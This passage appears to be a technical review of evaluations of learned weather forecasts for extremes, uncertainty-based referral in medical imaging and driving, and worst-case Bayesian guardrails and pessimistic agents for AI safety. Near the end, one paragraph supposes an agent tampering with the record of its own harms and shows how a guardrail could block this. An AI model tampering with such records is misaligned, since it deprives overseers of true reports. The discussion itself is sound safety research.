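| Forecast on uncertain days | 39°C | 42°C | 36°C or 42°C |
| Squared error, record days only | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Squared error, all days | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Records missed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If only record days are scored, always forecasting a record gets a perfect score, because its ten false alarms fall on other days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Over all 100 days, forecasting the average scores better, even though it misses every record. The average would fall further short of a more extreme record, so errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken don't prove that a model has a cap on what it can forecast.

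However, averaging cannot by itself explain why HRES did better on records. HRES is a single simulation, and a random simulation with no extra information does worse than the average even on record days, with a squared error of 18 compared with 9 for the average. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the coming weather, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or a reference dataset that favored it.

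*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by comparing HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on the records of 2022. Zhongwei Zhang had also led the earlier study of records. The table gives the results for heat, combined across forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of alarms that were false | Records forecast per actual record |
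|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES again generally beat the learned models when the score covered only observed records, but it lost to them on longer forecasts under a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size and it favours models trained on squared error.

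HRES missed fewer observed heat records than the learned models at least partly because it forecast too many heat records. Overforecasting does not explain its advantage for cold and wind, because HRES forecast about the right number of those records and still missed fewer than the learned models did.

For every 100 actual heat records, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems plausible for a deadly heatwave.

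Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from their calibration, or how well their values matched the outcomes. The models were similarly informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in calibration. In the example above, forecasting the average and always forecasting a record both single out the same 20 uncertain days, so anyone with past results could translate a forecast of either 39°C or 42°C into a 50% chance of a record. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied such a translation to forecasts for 2020 and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including for records. They fitted the translation to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows the models' potential, not what a forecaster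 could have achieved at the time.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the dilemma and also scored the cases in which a model forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. The choice of reference data also matters. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES did best when scored against its own starting estimates. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

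### Probability forecasts of record heat in 2022

A forecaster who gives probabilities does not have to choose between an average and an extreme. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. In the example, each of the three forecasts is wrong about a record on 10 of the 100 days, which gives a Brier score of 0.10. Forecasting a 50% chance on the 20 uncertain days halves the score to 0.05.

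In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used this approach to answer Zhang and colleagues. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on record heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which weather services commonly apply before issuing a forecast.

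| | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Improvement in Brier score at 72 hours | – | 14% | 24% | 21% |
| Actual records per forecast record | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | about 0.95 |

On 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature in London was higher than any of the 50 members of the physics ensemble had predicted, even 12 hours ahead. The learned models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

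The first row counts only observed records, so it has the same weakness as the scores that favoured HRES. The corrected physics ensemble matches WeatherNext 2 in that row partly because it forecasts too many records. The Brier score is stronger evidence because it also counts false alarms. The correction also shows that much of the physics ensemble's poor performance came from too narrow a range of forecasts, which simple statistics can widen without changing the equations.

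The learned models had a smaller advantage when evaluated against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and by 19% at 84 hours. About half of the station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

The main results use ECMWF's operational starting estimates as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. The two datasets often show different records. For 2022, ERA5 has about 623,000 record cases and the operational estimates have 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues consider the operational estimates more reliable because they use a newer model, more observations and a finer grid.

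Some of the events may not have been new to the learned models. Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They also measured depth, which is how far a value exceeded the old record, in standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes. If the old record is 40°C and the standard deviation is 1.5°C, a depth of 2 means 43°C.

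They scored the part of each forecast above a threshold $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty \bigl[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value of at most $z$, $x$ is the actual value, and the bracketed indicator is 1 when $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of something below the 40°C record. With $u$ at the record, the score is $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ if the temperature reaches 42°C, and $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$ if no record occurs. The score therefore penalises both misses and false alarms.

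When forecasts of heat two days ahead were scored against ERA5, four learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at a depth of 2. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and on those cases three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble. The learned ensembles scored better overall because they gave fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such extremes eight times as often as they occurred, though Van Velthoven and colleagues note that part of this excess may come from differences between ERA5's climate and the physics model's.

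The results for cold were more convincing. WeatherNext 2's average score on the 203 cases at a depth of 2 was about half the physics ensemble's. Results for wind were mixed, and only one of the four learned models still beat the physics ensemble at that depth in forecasts ten days ahead.

### Cyclone forecasts in 2025

Forecasts of tropical cyclones remain harder to judge than forecasts of heat. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent learned ensembles on cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. It also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak for much of the forecast, while the physics ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. The test included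 only cyclones that formed, so it did not measure false alarms.

A model can forecast cyclone winds that are too weak and still capture how wind relates to pressure. In FGN's forecasts, storms with lower pressure tended to have stronger winds, with a rank correlation of −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational estimates. ERA5 also underestimates peak winds, and the learned models may have inherited this error.

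Better training data can apparently correct this weakness in learned forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicted intensity better than specialised regional physics models despite a far coarser input grid, and its track forecasts were more than a day ahead of those from the best global models.

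### Events without a precedent anywhere

Learned models can forecast recent heat records at least as well as a leading physics-based ensemble. But a local record often has precedents in other places, so this does not show how the models would handle an event unlike anything in their training data.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than the training maximum.

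During the training period, storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned from these storms, a process they call translocation, and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms because that would take too much computation, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the flood quite accurately.

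Good forecasts are also weak evidence that a network has learned the laws of physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards. One gave useful estimates up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward counterpart gave useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing then magnify every small error. The researchers argue that learned models forecast well partly because their data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, whose errors grow quickest. A strict physical model has to simulate more of these motions, which can make it less accurate on ordinary weather.

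Learned models have done worse at estimating how often very rare events occur. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of output from a simple physics-based climate model. They then used it to simulate 50,000 summers and count week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. The network got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade.

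The same network was very useful in a second method, where it guided the physics model. The physics model ran 400 simulations, and the network regularly forecast which of them were heading towards a heatwave. The method copied those simulations, dropped some of the others, and corrected the probabilities to account for this selection. It gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years, and for very rare events it could need about a hundredth of the usual computation. Because the physics model produced every heatwave, a poor forecast from the network would mainly waste computing time. The frequencies apply to the simulated climate, which may differ from the real one.

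NeuralGCM gives the equations a similar role inside the forecast, but its network must still learn from data how clouds and rain behave, and these processes help drive tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues (2025) list hybrids among the designs whose ability to extrapolate still needs careful testing. A direct test would be to train NeuralGCM without Category 3 to 5 cyclones and check whether it can forecast them.

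## Bayesian uncertainty in medical imaging and driving

The weather networks trained without strong cyclones agreed even when they were all wrong about Hurricane Lee. A common safety plan in medicine and driving needs uncertainty scores that indicate errors more reliably than that agreement did. The model scores each case, and a score above a threshold sends the case to a doctor, hands control to the driver, or triggers a safe manoeuvre such as slowing down. Under this plan, a prior would only have to help flag errors, not prevent them.

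### Referring the most uncertain cases

Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A hospital sends the 200 most uncertain scans to a doctor, who reads them all correctly, and accepts the network's answers on the other 800. The benefit depends on how many of the 50 errors are among the 200 scans the doctor reads.

| Where the errors fall | Errors referred | Errors left | Error rate of the 800 |
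|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among uncertain scans | 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Anywhere, at random | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| Mostly among confident scans | 4 | 46 | 5.75% |

In the first row, the doctor reads 20% of the scans and catches 80% of the errors. But the network is confident about the ten errors that remain, and they might all involve a form of the disease that was missing from the training data. If the network is more confident about those ten scans than about half of all the scans, referring 50% instead of 20% catches none of them. The error rate of the automated scans then rises to 2%, because the 300 additional scans the doctor reads are all ones the network had right.

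The usual uncertainty score is the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose $M$ networks, or $M$ samples from a posterior, give probabilities of disease $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The sum is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and $I$, the mutual information, measures their disagreement. If two networks both output a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and $I$ is zero. If one outputs 0.01 and the other 0.99, the total is also 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it come from disagreement. With only two possible diagnoses, the total depends only on the average probability, so referring scans by this score means referring those whose average is closest to 0.5.

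Entropy doesn't measure how harmful an error would be. A scan with a 5% probability of disease has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so it would probably stay below the threshold. If a missed disease does 50 times the harm of an unnecessary follow-up, sending the patient home has an expected harm of 2.5, compared with at most 1 for the follow-up. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore splits the disagreement by diagnosis, so that doubt about a severe eye disease can be given more weight than doubt about a mild one.

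### Ensembles and Bayesian methods on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early broad comparison on image, text and advertising data. They tested plain networks, ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of the last two methods applied only to a network's last layer. They also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on validation data.

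The photographs had 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Ensembles did best under distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems, and the last-layer methods did worse than a plain network on distorted photographs. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on distorted ones, and it made the probabilities worse on the shifted advertising data.

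*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of this test and again found that ensembles did best, but they still did poorly under strong distortion. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 57.5% under the strongest distortion. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.206. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence under that distortion was about 78%.

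Rankings of methods are less reliable when there is little data. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on subsets of several sizes from five regression datasets, using 50 random subsets of each size. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout clearly beat ensembles with 50 training examples but clearly lost to them with 200. On data about the strength of concrete, neither was clearly better even with 500 examples. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans therefore can't rely on a ranking from a large benchmark.

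Ensembles also did best on text in the 2019 comparison, but its text network was tiny by modern standards. In the 2026 tests of language-model adapters described earlier, even a fully Bayesian method was poorly calibrated on several subjects far from its training questions. Uncertainty estimates therefore seem to deteriorate under shift in language models too. It is less clear that ensembles still do best there, and training several large language models to compare their answers would be very expensive.

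### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to decide whether a photograph of the retina showed at least moderate disease, the point at which guidelines call for a specialist. They tested two kinds of shift between training and test data. For the severity shift, they trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested on severe cases. For the country shift, they trained on scans from the United States and tested on scans from India, which came from different equipment and had more visual noise.

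The table gives the accuracy on the scans left to the network, for five of the twelve methods. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | Severe cases, no referral | Severe cases, 50% referred | India, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MAP) | 74.4 | 93.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
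| Dropout | 86.4 | 99.5 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Mean-field | 71.5 | 86.7 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 73.5 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Every eye in the severity test was diseased, so every error was a missed case. Of 3,524 severe cases, the plain network missed about 900. After it referred the most uncertain half to doctors, it still missed about 120 of the rest, while dropout missed about nine. These errors are the dangerous ones because no doctor would review them. Once referral began, the deep ensemble and mean-field inference both did worse than the plain network.

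On the Indian scans, the methods ranked very differently. Dropout was barely better than the plain network after referral, and mean-field inference, among the worst methods on severe cases, was one of the best. The plain network's accuracy was slightly lower after referring 70% of the scans than before referring any, so its uncertainty was no more useful than choosing scans to refer at random. Its AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones fell from 92% on all the scans to 55% on those not referred.

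A conventional test would have missed this problem. Britain's National Health Service sets minimum rates for detecting disease and for clearing healthy eyes, and nearly every method met them on the Indian scans. The networks' uncertainty did not reveal that the scans were unfamiliar, either. When Band and colleagues used it to tell Indian scans from American ones, the plain network had an AUROC of 38%, which means its uncertainty was usually lower on the Indian scans. The best method reached 52%, about as good as guessing.

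Using a small set of Indian scans to choose between trained models improved referral considerably, even though none of the models had been trained on those scans. This is useful if engineers know where they will deploy a system, but it requires data from the new setting.

### What average calibration leaves out

On the Indian scans, the plain network and mean-field inference had the same expected calibration error, 0.13. Yet after each had referred 70% of the scans, the plain network was wrong on 14.6% of the rest and mean-field inference on 7.3%. The calculation of this error shows why it can be such a poor guide. It sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

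$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_s) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_s)\bigr|$$

A network that is 90% confident about every scan and right about 90% of them has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which scans to refer. Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error, but it doesn't change how a single two-class network ranks scans by confidence, so the network still refers the same scans at a given referral rate.

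Average calibration can also hide rare errors. A network that is 99% confident about each of 10,000 scans and wrong about 100 of them is perfectly calibrated. But if those 100 errors include the only 20 scans that show a rare tumour, the network misses that tumour every time with 99% confidence. Those 20 scans can raise the calibration error by at most 0.002.

### Newer clinical tests

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a referral rule works at a new site without adjustment. Five networks assessed ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. If the networks disagreed too much, or agreed on an intermediate probability of cancer, the system referred the image to a radiologist. Otherwise it suggested either a biopsy or no biopsy.

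The system referred 31% of held-out images from the original dataset to radiologists. It suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant images. Sadib and colleagues also applied the system with fixed thresholds to 614 images from a second dataset. It referred 63% of them to radiologists with the corresponding thresholds and 84% with a stricter version they had chosen in advance. None of the malignant images received a suggestion of no biopsy, but the system made only six such suggestions.

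The fallback worked in one sense, because the networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images and sent more of them to people. But a hospital that had planned for 31% would need twice as much of its radiologists' time. The remaining advice was also worse, as the share of biopsy suggestions that were for malignant images fell from 95% to 62%. Cancer was less common in the second dataset, but by a rough calculation that alone would have reduced the share only to about 83%.

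The same study provides evidence against crediting the ensemble for the results. On the original dataset, a single network that referred images by its own confidence sent 33.3% to radiologists and wrongly suggested no biopsy for 0.26% of malignant images. The ensemble, using the same kind of score, had rates of 32.3% and 0.14%. Ordinary confidence also ranked the ensemble's errors better than disagreement among its networks did. The study did not repeat the single-network comparison on the second dataset, where averaging might have mattered more.

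*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) compared different last layers on top of a large, fixed, pretrained eye-image network. On 366 of the Indian scans, a layer designed to be less certain far from its training data missed 3 of 154 diseased eyes. Referring the most uncertain 20% caught all three. Mardhani had chosen this version for its high detection rate, apparently on the same validation scans, so the result may overstate the layer's performance.

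The success did not carry over to a second dataset, DDR. Without retraining, the same layer missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Referring the most uncertain 20% of scans caught 97 of those missed cases and left 519, while referring 20% of scans at random would have caught about 123.

Mardhani also trained new layers on DDR itself. A variational Bayesian layer missed 129 diseased eyes and an ordinary layer missed 188, but the Bayesian layer raised 307 false alarms and the ordinary one raised 199. Another version of the Bayesian layer, chosen for its overall fit instead of its detection rate, missed 230 diseased eyes. The choice of version therefore mattered more than whether the layer was Bayesian. Lowering the ordinary layer's threshold to 3% eliminated missed cases but flagged 928 of 1,034 healthy eyes. A fair test of an uncertainty method has to include false alarms and the doctor's workload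 as well as missed cases.

### Driving in unfamiliar places

A car can't wait for a specialist, so it often falls back on a more cautious plan. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of networks on a simulated autopilot's driving in one town. Each network learned to score paths by how likely the autopilot was to take them. The planner then combined the networks' scores and looked for a high-scoring path towards the destination.

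Suppose the car meets its first roundabout and the networks give these scores, which are logarithms of probabilities (higher is better):

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Around the curve | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A planner that uses only network 1 drives straight across the island. Planners that use the average or the worst score go around it. The average score is a mean of log probabilities, so one very low value can outweigh two high ones, which makes this rule more cautious than ordinary Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging uses the probabilities instead of their logarithms and would give about 0.25 for driving straight across and 0.05 for going around, so the car would cross the island.

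Filos and colleagues tested these rules in situations that were missing from the training town. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Rule | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
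| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The best-score rule, which serves as a control, also uses several networks but scores each path by the network that rates it highest. It was no better overall than a single network. Using several networks was therefore not enough, and the gain came from letting one network's low rating count against a path. Some of the differences are uncertain, particularly on unusual turns, where the results varied a lot between runs. Even the most successful rule failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

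The researchers also looked at 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning four seconds before impact, but a single network's own score was not. Another version of the system prompted an expert to take over when disagreement passed a threshold, then learned from what the expert did. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which was always ready to take over, unlike the operator in Tempe.

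Running several full networks in a car takes a lot of computation, as *Mimir* (2025) points out, and newer systems often use substitutes that need less. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that generates many candidate paths, and a simple rule based on their spread improved its driving in the same simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement among several output layers that share the rest of one network. This sharing probably has a drawback, because if the shared part fails to detect a pedestrian, all the output layers may make the same wrong prediction that the road is clear.

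*DriveMind* (2026) keeps several weighted hypotheses and updates them as the scene develops. In one example with a cyclist, it started with four equally weighted hypotheses and ended with weights of 0.78 on slowing down and 0.22 on stopping. The entropy of the weights fell from 1.39 to 0.53 nats, but the car could still stop if the cyclist did something unexpected.

### Whether the prior, the averaging or the fallback helps

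The best argument for crediting the prior is how well mean-field inference performed on the Indian scans. Its prior penalizes overly narrow distributions over the weights, which may have left more uncertainty about unfamiliar images. But Band and colleagues centred that prior on the values found in training, so it affected only the spread of the weights and contained no knowledge about eyes. In the driving experiment, the prior only supplied the networks' random starting weights. Differences in the prior cannot explain the sleep-scoring results of Sørensen and colleagues either.

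Prior knowledge therefore explains very little of the gains in these tests, partly because the priors contained so little of it. The results do not show what a more informative prior could do. More accurate computation with the same priors might not help, since exact Bayesian averaging can also fail when the test data differ from the training data.

The evidence for averaging is stronger. Larger single networks did not match ensembles in the 2019 comparison, and ensembles gave the largest gains on shifted sleep recordings. But averaging added little on familiar thyroid images and nothing on severe eye disease.

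Referring uncertain scans to doctors made the largest difference on familiar data. On the American retina scans, the plain network made 114 errors per 1,000 scans and the deep ensemble made 97. When each model referred the half it was most uncertain about, the error rate on the rest fell to 41 per 1,000 for the plain network and 28 for the ensemble. This took a great deal of doctors' time, but referring a random half would have taken just as much and left the plain network's error rate at 114.

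On the Indian scans, neither averaging nor referral reduced errors much on its own. The plain network made 138 errors per 1,000, the ensemble 125, and the plain network with half its scans referred 124. The ensemble with referral made 76. Averaging seems to have helped mainly by improving the choice of which scans to refer. On severe cases, however, the ensemble did worse than the plain network after referral, with 102 errors per 1,000 against 68. A hospital could not have known from the American scans which of these results to expect.

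## Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

The car planner of Filos and colleagues improved when a low rating from one network could count heavily against a path, even if the other networks rated it highly. Safety researchers have proposed a similar rule that judges each action by the worst hypothesis about the world that is still plausible.

Suppose three hypotheses remain after a system has seen its data, and they disagree about whether an action will cause harm.

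| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is $0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 0.094. A safety check that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow this one, even though it has a 90% chance of causing harm if C is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the situation to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which, and the others can outvote that person. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the danger, the committee has to use its most worried member's estimate.

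If the posterior is right, 0.094 is the correct probability, and a system that weighs it against a large enough loss will already be cautious. The worst-case rule is useful when the posterior may be wrong. As in the earlier braking example, it leads to the same action even if the dangerous hypothesis becomes less probable, as long as that hypothesis still counts as plausible.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

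Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply this rule to an idealised agent that seeks reward. Its hypotheses are world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. At each step the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. In the example above, $\beta = 0.85$ leaves out C and $\beta = 0.95$ includes it. The agent then follows the plan

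$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

An agent like this rarely tries anything new, because some plausible model usually predicts that it will go badly. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It asks if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

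If the prior gives some probability to the true world and the true mentor, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent will never be the first to cause it:

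$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

Here $w$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number $c_E$ comes from a second model, which makes the same predictions as the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data from before $E$ can separate the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$ until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the second model probably stays in the agent's set. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent in advance, though its models must be rich enough to include a test for $E$.

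The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a 95% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99995$. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 100 bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about $10^{-30}$, and $1-\beta$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-33}$. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the probability of the true model, but it doesn't change $c_E$.

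The theorem also treats disasters and welcome surprises alike. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of disaster would also refuse to be the first to try a new cure. The theorem offers no protection against an event that has already happened once.

Plaut and colleagues point out that reward guarantees of this kind compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still satisfy the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is computationally feasible only with very simple models.

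### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the worst-case rule as a guardrail, a check that can block an agent's actions. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis and blocks the action if this exceeds a chosen limit. To decide what counts as plausible, it ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps the $n$th if

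$$P(h_n \mid D) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(h_m \mid D)$$

In the example, A always stays. B's 0.3 is a third of the running total of 0.9, and C's 0.1 is a tenth of the total of 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the worst-case probability of harm is 0.01. This is about a ninth of the average, so the rule can be less cautious than averaging. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps all three, and the worst case is 0.9.

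The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, $P(\text{truth})$. If

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\text{truth})$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step, however long the system runs. The highest probability of harm in the set is then never below the true one. The observations don't have to be independent of each other, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

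The proof tracks $W = 1/P(\text{truth} \mid D)$. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, so $W = 2$. A warning light has a 50% chance of coming on under the true hypothesis and an 80% chance under the false one. If it comes on, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls to 0.385 and $W$ rises to 2.6. If it stays off, the posterior rises to 0.714 and $W$ falls to 1.4. Under the true hypothesis each outcome happens half the time, so the average $W$ is still 2.

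In general, $W$ is never negative and does not rise on average when the data come from the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $W$ ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is therefore at most $1/k$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price does not rise on average. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, investors could make an expected profit by buying it and selling it then. Setting $k = 1/\delta$ shows that the posterior of the truth has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta P(\text{truth})$. The guardrail keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$, so it keeps the true one unless its posterior falls below $\alpha$.

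If A, B and C had equal priors, $\alpha = 0.05$ would give a guarantee of nearly 85%, and a 99% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below 0.0033. Nobody knows $P(\text{truth})$, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. An engineer can choose a tiny $\alpha$ to be safe, but that adds hypotheses to the set, and some hypothesis in it may predict disaster for almost any action.

If the prior gives the truth zero probability, no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two coins, biased equally in opposite directions. The posterior swings between the two wrong hypotheses forever. Similarly, if none of a car's hypotheses includes pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, the worst of them gives the car no reason to brake for one.

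For independent data, a version of the bound does not require choosing $\alpha$. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is C in the example. Given enough data, the probability of harm under that hypothesis is never below the true probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

The bound could also help against an agent that tampers with the record of its own harms. "Harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" predict the same data while the record is accurate, so a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both. If tampering is a harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false record would be evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

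### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard problem called a bandit. Each arm has ten visible features that are either on or off. Its average payout is the number of features that are on and also appear on a hidden list, but individual payouts vary randomly. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. It learns from each payout and tends to choose arms it expects to pay well. But if any payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is close to the average payout expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous.

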